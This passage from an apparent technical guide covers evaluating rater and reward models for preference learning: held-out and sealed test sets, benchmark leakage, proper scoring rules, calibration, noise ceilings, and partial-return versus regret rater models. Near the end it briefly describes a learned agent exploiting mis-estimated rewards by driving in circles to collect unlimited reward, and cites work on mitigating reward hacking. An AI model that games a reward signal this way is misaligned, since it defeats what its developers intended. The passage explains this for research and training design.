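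A personalised model needs to be compared with models trained on other people's ratings. *TIGER* (2026) does this with reward models, each trained on one researcher's ratings of research ideas. If a researcher's own model predicts their ratings no better than the others do, it has probably learned what makes an idea good in general rather than what that researcher likes.

Many held-out sets change both the prompts and the raters, which makes a drop in accuracy hard to explain. With enough labels, a team can score models separately on each of the four combinations of old or new prompts and old or new raters. The old prompts need new pairs, or the leakage described earlier will inflate accuracy on them.

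### Newer policies and new interfaces

As a policy changes, the reward model has to judge different answers. The same survey notes that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer answers. In the experiment above, replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%, a larger drop than translating the prompts caused. But random words are a crude stand-in for a new policy's answers. Implicit reward models are policies trained directly on preferences, and their output probabilities supply the reward. The survey reports that their accuracy fell by up to 7% on answers from a different policy.

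To run this test, a team samples answers from the newer policy and asks raters to compare them. If the reward model predicts these comparisons well, that supports using it on that policy, but further training can make the policy's answers differ from the ones tested.

Changing how people make or report a judgment can matter more than anything else in the table. In competitions reported in 2010, Erev and colleagues gave people the same problems in three formats. Stochastic prospect theory was the best model when people read the odds, with an equivalent number of observations (ENO) of 81. The organisers also used it to predict choices by people who had learned the odds from experience. Its ENO was 2.34 when people sampled the options before choosing and 2.19 when they chose repeatedly, while predicting 50% for every problem would have scored 5.42 and 6.75. The reverse transfer also failed,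 as the ENO of the winning model for the sampling format fell from 26 to 1.13 when people read the odds, where a constant 50% scored 1.89.

The failure came from the competition problems with rare outcomes. In those problems, the share of people who gambled after reading the odds was negatively correlated with the share who gambled after sampling (−0.33), while in the other problems the correlation was 0.72. A test with few rare outcomes would have made the models seem to transfer much better than they did.

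This is the closest available evidence on rating interfaces, but it is not very close because the formats changed what people knew about the options. Reading code and running it may also give raters different information. Showing the same two answers side by side instead of one above the other probably matters much less. Teams can check whether an interface change matters by having raters judge the same few hundred pairs in both interfaces.

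The format of a test can also change which reward model scores higher. *RM-OPD* (2026) compares two ways of training a reward model on several subjects. One trains specialists and then combines them, while the other trains on all the subjects together. On creative writing, the combined specialists scored 5.3 percentage points higher at picking the best of several answers, but 2.8 points lower at choosing between two. A team should test reward models in the format in which it will use them.

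### When the test set stops being unseen

Comparing many models on one held-out set inflates the winner's score, especially when the set has few labels. Suppose 20 reward models all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a team tests them on 500 labels. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 74% on average, by luck. With 5,000 labels, it will score about 71%. Real candidates tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect. Scores also inflate, more gradually, when a team tests one model on the same set after every change and keeps the changes that raise its score.

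The final score should therefore come from labels that the team did not use for training or for choosing between models. Public benchmarks rarely qualify, because anyone can test on them as often as they like. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes RewardBench, once a popular test for reward models, as no longer relevant for the strongest ones. The best scores exceed 95%, leaving little room for improvement without overfitting. Some items also contain accidental clues. In the maths questions, for instance, the correct answers put the result in a box, while the incorrect ones put it after a heading.

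Test questions also end up in training data. Lambert lists several cases that researchers found by searching for shared runs of eight words, including an overlap between UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and the TruthfulQA benchmark. A team can search its own labels this way, but it usually can't search the training data of the language model it turns into a reward model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, trained only to predict text, could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers. Giving no credit for the leaked items changed the models' ranking.

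The remedy is to test the final candidates on a sealed set of ratings. The team writes or collects new prompts, gathers labels on them, and has someone outside the project keep the results until the candidates are final. Erev and colleagues took a similar precaution by not looking at their competition results until submissions had closed. The team should also decide beforehand which prompts, raters and interfaces the model is meant to cover, and draw the set from those. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, asks that the scope of economic theories also be fixed in advance, so that nobody can narrow a theory's claims after seeing where it fails. The team then opens the set once, to test one or two finalists. If the results are disappointing and the team revises the model, it will need a new sealed set.

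## Scoring the predictions and estimating the best possible score

A rater model gives a probability but a rater makes a single choice, so a team needs a rule for scoring one against the other. Let p be the predicted probability that the rater picks answer A, and let y be 1 if they do and 0 if they pick B. Three scores are common:

- Accuracy is the share of labels in which the rater picked the answer with the higher predicted probability.
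- Squared error is the average of (y − p)².
- Log loss is the average of −ln p over the labels for A and −ln(1 − p) over the labels for B.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A on every pair in the test set. A model that always predicts A gets 70% of the labels right. No model can do better if its only input is the two answers, because the answers don't show which raters will disagree.

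| Predicted probability of A | Accuracy | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (by guessing) | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 55% | 70% | 0.233 | 0.658 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.273 | 0.935 |

The four models that favour A all have the same accuracy, although the last two have a higher log loss than a constant prediction of 50%. Squared error and log loss are both lowest at 70%. If q is the true share of raters who prefer A, the expected squared error is

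q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Expected log loss also splits into a fixed part, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), and a penalty that is zero only when p equals q. For q = 0.7 the fixed part is 0.611, so no model can have an expected log loss below 0.611.

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true probability, and strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. Squared error and log loss are strictly proper. Accuracy isn't, because if the true probability is 70%, any prediction above 50% does equally well. Average absolute error isn't even proper. In the same example, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, where p is the predicted probability, so a model does best by predicting 100%.

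In the 2010 competition data, on the problems that Erev and colleagues used for fitting, deterministic prospect theory agreed with the majority's choice 95% of the time, and the stochastic version 89%. A team that looked only at accuracy would have picked the deterministic version, even though its squared distance from the observed shares was eight times that of the stochastic version.

Reward models can differ in the same way. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 100,000 comparisons using five training objectives. For each objective, they compared ordinary labels with three sets of "soft" targets, which give a preference probability instead of a plain win or loss. In all 15 combinations, accuracy was within one percentage point of the same objective's accuracy with ordinary labels. But the average difference in reward between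 two answers was 7% to 22% smaller with soft targets. Under the Bradley-Terry model, smaller differences mean less confident predictions, and we can't tell from accuracy whether the lower confidence is an improvement.

Log loss and squared error can also rank models differently, mainly because of confident mistakes. If a model gives a probability of 0.1% to the answer a rater picks, that label adds 6.9 to the total log loss but just under 1 to the total squared error. A few accidental clicks can therefore dominate the log loss of a very confident model. Including random answers in the rater model limits this effect. With the 10% rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed, no label can add more than 3.0 to the total log loss. Log loss is the natural main score for reward learning because reward models are usually trained to minimise it, but squared error is worth reporting too. If the two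 disagree, the team should look at the labels with the highest loss before choosing a model.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often outcomes occur. For example, raters pick A on 70% of the comparisons where the model gives A a 70% chance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, points out that calibration describes groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single answer.

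The usual measure is expected calibration error. The team sorts the predictions into bins, finds the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of labels in its bin. Suppose half the predictions average 90% and come true 80% of the time, while the other half average 60% and come true 62% of the time. The error is then (10 + 2)/2, or six percentage points.

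A model can have low calibration error and still be useless. If the team assigns the letters A and B at random, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which item a rater will prefer. Calibration error is best used to find out why a model's log loss is high.

Thies and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of reward models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard by converting each model's rewards for four answers into a probability that each was the best. Calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for maths and precise instructions. They suggest that confidence is a poorer guide to correctness in maths because a small error can ruin an answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that its training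 method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 70% to 81% and reduced calibration error from 27% to 11%. A further tuning step raised accuracy to 91% and reduced calibration error to 5%.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can identify an answer already known to be better. A model can be well calibrated on that task and still badly misjudge how often raters disagree, so a team choosing a rater model has to measure calibration on its own raters' labels.

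Temperature scaling is a simple remedy for overconfidence that divides every difference in reward by the same number, T. If a model predicts 84.5% wherever the true share is 70%, its reward differences are twice as large as they should be. Setting T to 2 lowers the log loss from 0.677 to 0.611 and leaves accuracy unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes fine-tuned transformer classifiers as almost universally overconfident and recommends temperature scaling for all of them. The team should fit T on prompts held out from both training and the final test.

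Scoring each candidate before and after this step separates errors of scale from other errors. If two rater models' scores differ only before it, one of the models had the wrong scale. If the scores still differ afterwards, the models' predictions differ in a way that rescaling can't fix, such as in which comparisons they predict raters will find difficult.

A single temperature can't correct every error in the predicted probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* describes a system, Jev, that rounds its probabilities to two decimals and gives exactly 1.00 to one option in about three quarters of its answers. No temperature changes a prediction of 100%, and one such prediction that turns out wrong makes the log loss infinite. The right correction may also vary with the prompt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, the same reward can mean a different probability of good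 quality for a coding question than for creative writing, and any correction goes out of date as training changes the policy's outputs. These points concern the quality of single answers, but a team can check whether they apply to comparisons by computing calibration error separately for each type of prompt.

### Equivalent number of observations

A squared error of 0.23 means little by itself. The equivalent number of observations (ENO) translates it into a number of people.

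Imagine predicting the next rater's choice on a pair from the share of n earlier raters who picked A. Let S² be the variance of individual choices on the same pair, averaged over pairs. For a 70–30 split it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The forecast's expected squared error is S² + S²/n. The first part comes from the next rater's unpredictability, and the second from having only n raters to estimate the share. If MSE is a model's squared error on individual choices, the model predicts as well as n raters when

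MSE = S² + S²/n

Solving for n gives

ENO = S² / (MSE − S²)

The best model of described gambles in 2010, stochastic prospect theory, had a published error of 0.0102. This is its average squared distance from the share of 20 participants who gambled, so it needs converting to an error on individual choices. For any problem, the average squared error on individuals equals the squared distance from their share plus share × (1 − share). The second quantity averages S² × 19/20, because the standard estimate of S² divides by 19 instead of 20. S² was 0.1636, so

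MSE = 0.0102 + 0.1636 × 19/20 = 0.1656

ENO = 0.1636 / (0.1656 − 0.1636) ≈ 81

(The last step uses the unrounded difference, 0.00202.)

The article by Erev and colleagues prints the factor as 20/19, which must be a mistake for 19/20. The printed factor would give an ENO of 8.7, but the article's results table lists 80.99. The 60 published shares also support 19/20, since their average share × (1 − share) is about 0.155, as the formula requires. With 19/20, the formula reproduces the ENOs of the second- and third-placed entries, 31.95 and 19.66.

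The printed distance of 0.0126 for the winner, Haruvy's regression, gives the ENO of 37 mentioned earlier. The printed ENO of 56.36 would require a distance of about 0.0111, so either the printed distance or the printed ENO is wrong.

High ENOs are unstable because MSE − S² is a small difference between two much larger numbers. If the distance for stochastic prospect theory had been 0.0092 instead of 0.0102, its ENO would have been 160. On a small test set, the difference can be negative. Erev and colleagues warn that the conversion is reliable only if researchers fix the model's parameters in advance and draw the test problems at random from the same distribution.

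A reward-learning team can calculate an ENO with just two independent labels per pair, because S² is half the rate at which two raters disagree. If raters disagree on 42% of pairs, S² is 0.21, and a model with a squared error of 0.23 has an ENO of 10.5. The model would then be more informative about each new pair than asking three people.

The ENO also provides a way to combine a model's prediction with new ratings. Suppose a model with an ENO of 10 predicts 60% for A, and four of five new raters pick A. Counting the model as ten raters gives a combined estimate of (10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8)/15, or 67%.

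### Completeness

Completeness places a model on a scale from a naive baseline to the best achievable score:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

In the 70–30 example, a constant prediction of 50% has a log loss of 0.693 and the lowest possible log loss is 0.611. A model that scores 0.64 has a completeness of (0.693 − 0.64)/(0.693 − 0.611), or about 0.65. This is hard to see from the raw score, because 0.64 is much closer to 0.693 than to zero, the log loss of perfect predictions.

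*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) introduced the measure because the same accuracy can be excellent for one task and terrible for another. For example, 55% accuracy would be a striking success when predicting whether a share price will rise, but a bad result when predicting the Earth's movements. In the paper's tests, prospect theory was 95% complete when predicting how people value gambles, even though its mean squared error of 67.38 sounds large. The best model of how people try to imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

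Completeness depends on the baseline. If the team replaces the constant 50% prediction with a rule based on length that has a log loss of 0.673, the same model's completeness drops from 0.65 to 0.53. Both figures are correct, so a report has to name the baseline.

The best possible score also depends on what information the models receive. Suppose the 70–30 split arises because 70% of raters always prefer the shorter answer and 30% always prefer the longer. A model that sees each rater's earlier labels could predict almost every choice, and 0.611 would no longer be the limit. A personalised model may therefore predict much better than a pooled model that is 100% complete. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that if a model is far from complete, it is worth looking for a better model with the same inputs, and if it is nearly complete, further progress requires new inputs.

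### How to estimate the best possible score

The best possible score is often called the noise ceiling, even for scores where lower is better. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they have to estimate it. An error in the estimate changes every model's completeness.

The most direct method is a lookup table that predicts each new label from the share of earlier raters who picked A. It works well with hundreds of labels per pair but can predict badly with only a few. If the true split is 70–30 and the table has four labels per pair, its expected squared error is 0.21 × 1.25 = 0.2625, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% every time. The problem is more severe for log loss, because four labels for A lead to a prediction of 100%, and the loss is then infinite if the next rater picks B.

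If the table includes the label it is predicting, the error goes the other way and the ceiling is too good to reach. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) had five professional designers judge each comparison of AI-generated graphics. It reports a "single-rater ceiling" of 74.1%, the average share of the five who sided with the majority, which counts each designer's own vote toward that majority. Five people tossing coins would score 68.75% on this measure, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. If every pair had a true split of 70–30, the measure would give about 74.6% rather than 70%. The paper's small network, trained on these judgments, reached 61.1%, which is therefore probably closer to the real limit than it appears.

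*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) calculates an upper bound on the ceiling by averaging everyone's judgments, including those of the participant being predicted, and a lower bound by leaving that participant out. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, builds the ceiling from one group, and scores both the ceiling and the model against the other. If a model beats the ceiling by more than chance would explain, the researchers treat the result as a possible error rather than as superhuman performance, and check for a faulty ceiling, leaked test labels or a mismatch in procedure.

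For squared error, teams can avoid the problem by using S², which they can estimate without bias from just two labels per pair. Log loss has no equally simple correction. If teams treat each pair's observed split as the true one and calculate the log loss of predicting it, the result is too low on average. With five raters and a true split of 70–30, it averages 0.491 instead of 0.611, because small samples look more unanimous than the raters are.

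Instead of using repeated labels, we can train a flexible learner and use its score as an estimate of the best possible score. Liang notes that this is often the only option outside the laboratory, because the same item rarely occurs twice there. But the learner may also miss patterns, so its error is usually higher than the true minimum, which makes other models look more complete than they are. The table shows how each mistake affects the model with a log loss of 0.64.

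| How the team estimates the lowest possible log loss | Estimate | Apparent completeness |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.611 | 65% |
| Observed splits among five raters | 0.491 | 26% |
| A flexible learner that falls slightly short | 0.625 | 78% |

Training the flexible learner on increasing amounts of data helps show how far it falls short of the best possible score. If its error is still dropping at the full sample size, the true minimum is probably lower. A team can also collect 20 or more labels on each of a few hundred randomly chosen pairs and use them to check the learner's score on those pairs. Public data can help with a first attempt. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses preference datasets with several annotations per comparison, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, though the raters in those datasets may disagree with each other more or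 less than the team's own raters do.

The best possible score has to be estimated for the same target the model predicts, whether that is individual labels or majority votes. When 70% of raters prefer A, the majority among five raters prefers A 84% of the time. A model can therefore reach 84% accuracy against majority votes but only 70% against individual labels. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which used ratings of how safe a street looks, the highest correlation a model could achieve with the average rating was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. Collecting more ratings would raise a model's measured performance even if the model stayed the same.

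### Restrictiveness

A model can be nearly complete because it describes raters correctly or because it is flexible enough to describe almost any behaviour. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this flexibility. They generate many random sets of behaviour that meet only basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less. They then fit the model to each set and divide its error by that of a naive rule. The average ratio is the model's restrictiveness, which ranges from 0 if the model can fit every set to 1 if it never improves on the naive rule.

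Prospect theory with three parameters was nearly complete on real data but not very restrictive, because it also fitted the invented data well. A version with only the two probability-weighting parameters was almost as accurate on real data and was considerably more restrictive. In strategic games, a model in which people respond, with some random error, to an opponent who picks at random was more accurate and more restrictive than the cognitive hierarchy model.

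Restrictiveness still matters when models are tested on held-out data, because of the problem Busemeyer and Wang raised about large samples. With a large sample, a very flexible model will predict well whether or not raters behave as its inventor thought, so its good score is weak evidence for the inventor's ideas. A good score is stronger evidence for a restrictive model, which would have scored badly if raters had behaved differently.

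The restrictiveness of the Bradley-Terry model depends on the data. Suppose raters compare every pair among n answers to a prompt, and each answer has its own freely adjustable reward. If the invented log-odds are independent draws from one normal distribution centred on zero, and the error is squared distance in log-odds, the model's restrictiveness is 1 − 2/n. This is 0.8 for ten answers and zero for two, since some pair of rewards fits any split between two answers exactly. A dataset with only two answers per prompt can therefore test the model only through the patterns that the reward network has to share across prompts. Adding an unrestricted cycle term reduces the model's restrictiveness to zero for any number of answers.

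Counting parameters is a poor way to judge how flexible a model is or how stable its predictions will be. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compared two theories of risky choice with two parameters each: expected utility, and dual theory, which changes how people weigh probabilities and can fit a much wider range of behaviour. In 10,000 simulated experiments in which expected utility was true, cross-validation chose it only 68% of the time. When dual theory was true, cross-validation chose it more than 99% of the time. The two parameters of expected utility have similar effects, so they are hard to estimate and the theory's predictions are unstable.

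Cueva's alternative adds a penalty to each model's fit, based on how well the model could fit every possible set of results. It picked the true theory 99% of the time in both cases. It also gives a single ranking, whereas completeness and restrictiveness leave two models unranked if one is more complete and the other more restrictive. But the simulated experiments had only 50 gambles each. The two penalties differed by 3.24 units of log-likelihood, which over 2,000 labels is less than 0.002 of log loss per label. For most reward-learning data, the penalty would change the ranking only of models that fit almost equally well.

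Einsiedler tests theories without fitting them, using the values that 179 people in Zurich put on 25 gambles. Fitted prospect theory was 97% complete on these data. Einsiedler instead drew parameter values at random from a plausible range, based on a meta-analysis of 166 papers, and scored the resulting predictions.

| Theory | Completeness when fitted | Average completeness with values from the literature | Share kept |
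|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.972 | 0.641 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.616 | 0.521 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.626 | 0.020 | 3% |

Expected utility and disappointment aversion, in which people give less weight to the better prize, look equally good by the usual test. But with its published values, disappointment aversion would have done hardly better than predicting the midpoint between the two prizes. About a third of prospect theory's completeness also came from fitting it to people in the same experiment. The meta-analysis included the study that supplied these data, so the test isn't perfectly independent, but one paper among 166 should make little difference.

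The published parameter values contribute a great deal to prospect theory's accuracy. When Einsiedler drew the parameters evenly from their whole permitted range, the theory's average completeness was −0.495, far worse than the midpoint rule. But averaging the predictions from all those draws gave a completeness of 0.81, because their errors largely cancelled out.

A team can run the same test on a rater model by scoring it on the new raters with the parameters from the team's last project, such as the rate of random answers, before refitting. If refitting improves the score a lot, the parameters are specific to one pool of raters, and the team should expect to estimate them again for the next pool.

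### When a difference in scores is real

A model that misjudges a prompt will probably get most of the labels on that prompt wrong. The labels are therefore not independent, and a test set of 5,000 labels contains less information than its size suggests. Suppose accuracy is 70% on 500 prompts with ten labels each. Treating the labels as independent gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points, but if the correlation between errors on the same prompt is 0.2, the correct standard error is 1.08 points.

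Labels from the same rater are also correlated. *PEBS* starts from the observation that raters use rating scales in systematically different ways. In the graphics study, the share of images that a designer flagged for "major" hallucinations ranged from 3% to 26%. A test set of 100,000 labels from ten people therefore gives a very precise estimate of how well a model predicts those ten, but a much less precise estimate of how well it would predict someone new.

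The bootstrap handles both problems by resampling whole prompts and whole raters. The team draws a new list of prompts from the test set, with repeats allowed, and does the same for raters. It then recalculates the score, weighting each label by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its rater was drawn. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an interval, which is usually slightly wider than it needs to be. Einsiedler resampled people this way, keeping each person's answers together. Resampling people alone gave prospect theory's 0.641 a standard error of 0.05.

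The team should compare two models by the difference between their scores on the same labels. Suppose their log losses are 0.640 and 0.632, each with a standard error of 0.008. Separate confidence intervals would largely overlap. But both models tend to predict the same labels poorly, and if their errors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is only 0.0025, so the gap of 0.008 is more than three standard errors. The bootstrap accounts for this correlation if the team calculates the difference within each repetition.

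Retraining adds another source of variation, since the same recipe with a different random seed produces a slightly different reward model. Lin and colleagues trained each of their models with three seeds, averaged the results and compared the models on shared prompts. With one seed per model, a team may mistake a difference caused by the seeds for a difference between the models.

Before opening the test set, the team should also decide the largest difference it would ignore. Suppose it chooses 0.005 in log loss. If the interval for the difference runs from −0.002 to 0.003, the models are tied for practical purposes, and the team can prefer the simpler or more restrictive one, or keep both and compare the policies they produce. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.03, it also includes zero, but the team has too few labels to tell whether the difference is small enough to ignore. Collecting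 more labels can settle this.

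## Comparing two rater models all the way to the policy they produce

When two rater models predict labels about equally well, a team can compare the policies they lead to. Knox and colleagues did this with human labels in 2022, on a task small enough that they knew the true rewards and the best possible policy. Both rater models use the Bradley-Terry formula, but they make different assumptions about what raters judge when comparing two short clips of behaviour.

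### Partial return and regret

The usual assumption, which Christiano and colleagues made for robots and Atari games, is that raters compare partial return, the sum of the rewards in each clip. Writing Σr for that sum, and σ for the function that turns a difference into a probability,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σr(A) − Σr(B))

According to *SP3O* (2026), most work still assumes this. Knox and colleagues proposed that raters compare regret instead, which measures how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour. Let V be the most reward the agent could still collect from a given situation if it acted perfectly from then on. When actions have predictable results,

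regret = V(start) − (Σr + V(end))

P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

The part in brackets is what the agent earned during the clip plus the most it can still earn afterwards. A clip has zero regret if every action in it is optimal, and each suboptimal action adds to the regret.

The two models make different predictions in a simple case. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination, and it starts five moves away in each of two clips. In clip A it drives two squares closer, and in clip B it drives two squares further away.

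| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| V(start) | −5 | −5 |
| V(end) | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial return model predicts that half of raters will prefer A. The regret model predicts 98%, which is surely closer to the truth.

The models can also favour opposite clips. Knox and colleagues describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because it contains no damage yet, but the second has the lower regret.

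When results depend on luck, the full version of regret compares each action's expected result with that of the best available action. Buying a winning lottery ticket then has the same regret as buying a losing one, because the decision was the same. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and the interface.

If two clips start in the same situation and run to the end of the task, with no randomness, the V terms cancel and the models make identical predictions. The choice between them therefore matters mainly when raters see only part of a task.

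### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues call a rater model identifiable if unlimited labels from raters who follow it would be enough to recover the best policies. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. Regret can't fall below zero, and only clips made up entirely of optimal actions reach zero. Unlimited labels on every possible pair are enough to find these clips, because no other clip is preferred to them more than half the time. The actions in these clips are the optimal ones for each situation, which is enough to determine the optimal policies. The proof holds whether or not raters make random errors.

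Partial return isn't identifiable in general. Suppose we add a constant c to the reward for every move. If both clips have three moves, both partial returns rise by 3c and the model's predictions stay the same, so we can't recover c from any number of such labels.

In the example above, adding 2 turns a loss of 1 point per move into a gain of 1 point, so the best policy changes from reaching the destination as fast as possible to never arriving. Regret does change with the constant, because the constant changes V. The same shift is harmless when a policy writes a single answer to each prompt, as InstructGPT did in training, because every answer gains the same amount.

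Partial return can also fail when raters make no errors. Suppose a safe action scores 0 points, and a risky one is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10 points. Error-free raters will rank winning first, the safe result second and losing last, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the risky action is better on average only if the prize is more than 10 points. Random errors help here because the share of raters who choose the prize is evidence of its size.

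These proofs assume raters who follow one model exactly. They show that regret-based labels would be more useful, but experiments are needed to find out whether people label that way.

### The delivery experiment

Participants judged the movements of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Besides the destination, the sheep and the ordinary roads, the grid had brick roads (−2 points per move), coins (+1) and roadblocks (−1). Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and drove the van on practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most three moves long. They could prefer either clip, call them the same or say that they couldn't tell.

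The researchers recruited 143 people. They dropped 58 because of a comprehension test and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 labels on 1,245 different pairs. Dropping almost two thirds of the raters probably made the labels cleaner than most teams can expect.

To test how well the two rater models predict, Knox and colleagues gave both models the true rewards and fitted only a scale factor, using 10-fold cross-validation. They also tried a more flexible model that fits separate weights for V(start), partial return and V(end).

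| Rater model | Log loss on held-out labels |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |
| Separate weights for the three parts of regret | 0.55 |

The gap between partial return and regret can't come from the rewards, and a single fitted number leaves little room for overfitting. But the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models favour different clips, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. All the losses are higher than they would be without ties, because even a perfect prediction of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on a label of "same".

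The fitted weights suggest that people departed from regret mostly at the start of the clip, which they gave only about half as much weight as partial return, while they gave the end nearly as much. Adding a rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the models.

Knox and colleagues then hid the true rewards and used each rater model to learn a reward function from the labels. They calculated the best policy for each learned reward function and scored it by the true rewards. A score of 0 is no better than moving at random, 1 is optimal, and they counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 labels or more, both rater models always led to near-optimal policies, although the regret model's average score was almost always slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies more often.

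The result was very different with only the first 1,437 labels. The regret model's policy scored 0.999 and the partial return model's scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random. The score can fall this low because a van that never finishes its route keeps accumulating penalties for its moves.

The researchers had collected labels in two stages, adding the second only to help the partial return model. In the first stage, both clips in a pair always had the same number of ordinary moves, so the labels couldn't show whether an extra move was good or bad in itself. The second stage included clips in which the van reached the end of its route after one or two moves. The researchers assumed that the rest of such a clip earns nothing, so comparing it with a longer one shows whether an extra move is better or worse than nothing. When they removed only the early-ending clips from the full data,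 the partial return model's score fell back to −12.7.

### Did better prediction lead to the better policy?

The regret model predicted labels better and also led to better policies, but the study doesn't show that the better predictions caused the better policies. The biggest difference between the policies came from missing pairs of clips, which hurt one rater model but not the other. When those pairs were present and labels were plentiful, the policies were nearly the same. The flexible model is also a small counterexample, because it predicted labels best of all, yet the regret model's policies matched or beat its policies at every amount of data.

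Regret-based labels are also more informative, which could explain the better policies even if both models predicted raters equally well. Knox and colleagues simulated 100 random delivery maps and had each rater model generate its own labels, so each model described its labels perfectly. With 30 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal policies on 83 maps and the partial return model on 73. With 3,000 labels, the figures were 96 and 91.

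The participants' training limits how far the results apply to other raters. They had learned the exact value of everything on the map and passed a test on it. The researchers needed this to score the policies, but most raters bring their own values. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour. But it still predicted better on a map that Knox and colleagues designed so that bad moves were obvious and the best route usually wasn't.

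The task was also tiny, with only six weights in its reward function and four directions in which an agent could move. The regret model needs V, which changes whenever the estimated rewards change, so the method has to keep re-estimating the best possible behaviour during training. Knox and colleagues approximated it using 70 policies prepared in advance. This would be much harder for an agent that writes text or uses a computer.

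Even raters who follow the regret model perfectly can cause problems if the trained policy is imperfect. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who imagines perfect driving will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car sometimes swerves, training on that preference could produce a policy that drives off the cliff.

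They propose a rater model that replaces optimal behaviour in the regret formula with the behaviour the rater expects from the agent. In their human study, changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, policies were usually best when raters' beliefs were close to what the agent could achieve after training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) instead models raters as adding the rewards in a clip to those they expect afterwards. The evidence for regret over partial return is therefore fairly good, but another model may better describe how people look ahead.

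Other researchers already build on the finding. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates its simulated human labels from regret because partial return matched real labels poorly. This is reasonable for testing a training method, but such labels are unsuitable for choosing between rater models because regret would predict them best by construction.

### Why the wrong rater model often works

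If people judge by regret, the success of developers who assume partial return is surprising. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Fitting the partial return model assigns each move a number so that the sums predict the labels. If raters judge by regret, the numbers that fit best are advantages, not rewards. The best available action has an advantage of zero, and any other action has a negative advantage equal in size to the long-run reward lost by taking it. In the two-clip example, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2, although both have a true reward of −1.

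A developer who mistakes exact advantages for rewards still gets the right policy. The highest total advantage any policy can achieve is zero, and only optimal actions achieve it. Training can also be faster, because the score for each move already includes its later consequences. In the paper's simulations, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true rewards.

Errors in the estimates can still produce a very bad policy. Adding a constant to every estimate changes no prediction, so the estimates may all be too high or too low by the same amount. If they are 1.5 too high in the two-clip example, a move towards the destination scores 1.5 and a move away scores −0.5. One move each way then earns 1 point, so the vehicle can collect an unlimited amount by driving in circles and never arriving. If the estimates are even slightly too low, the vehicle will end its route in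 a task where it ought to keep going forever.

As in the delivery experiment, the remedy is to add clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward. This moves the estimates towards the right level but doesn't fully correct them. A developer who is confident that the numbers are advantages can also skip the second round of training and take the highest-scoring action each time, since adding a constant doesn't change which action scores highest. Knox and colleagues compared this shortcut with treating the numbers as rewards in 1,080 simulated runs. The two performed differently in only 75, and in 73 of those, whether driving in circles had a positive or negative total correctly predicted which would do better. All these simulated labels followed the regret model, so the explanation depends on real raters roughly following it too.

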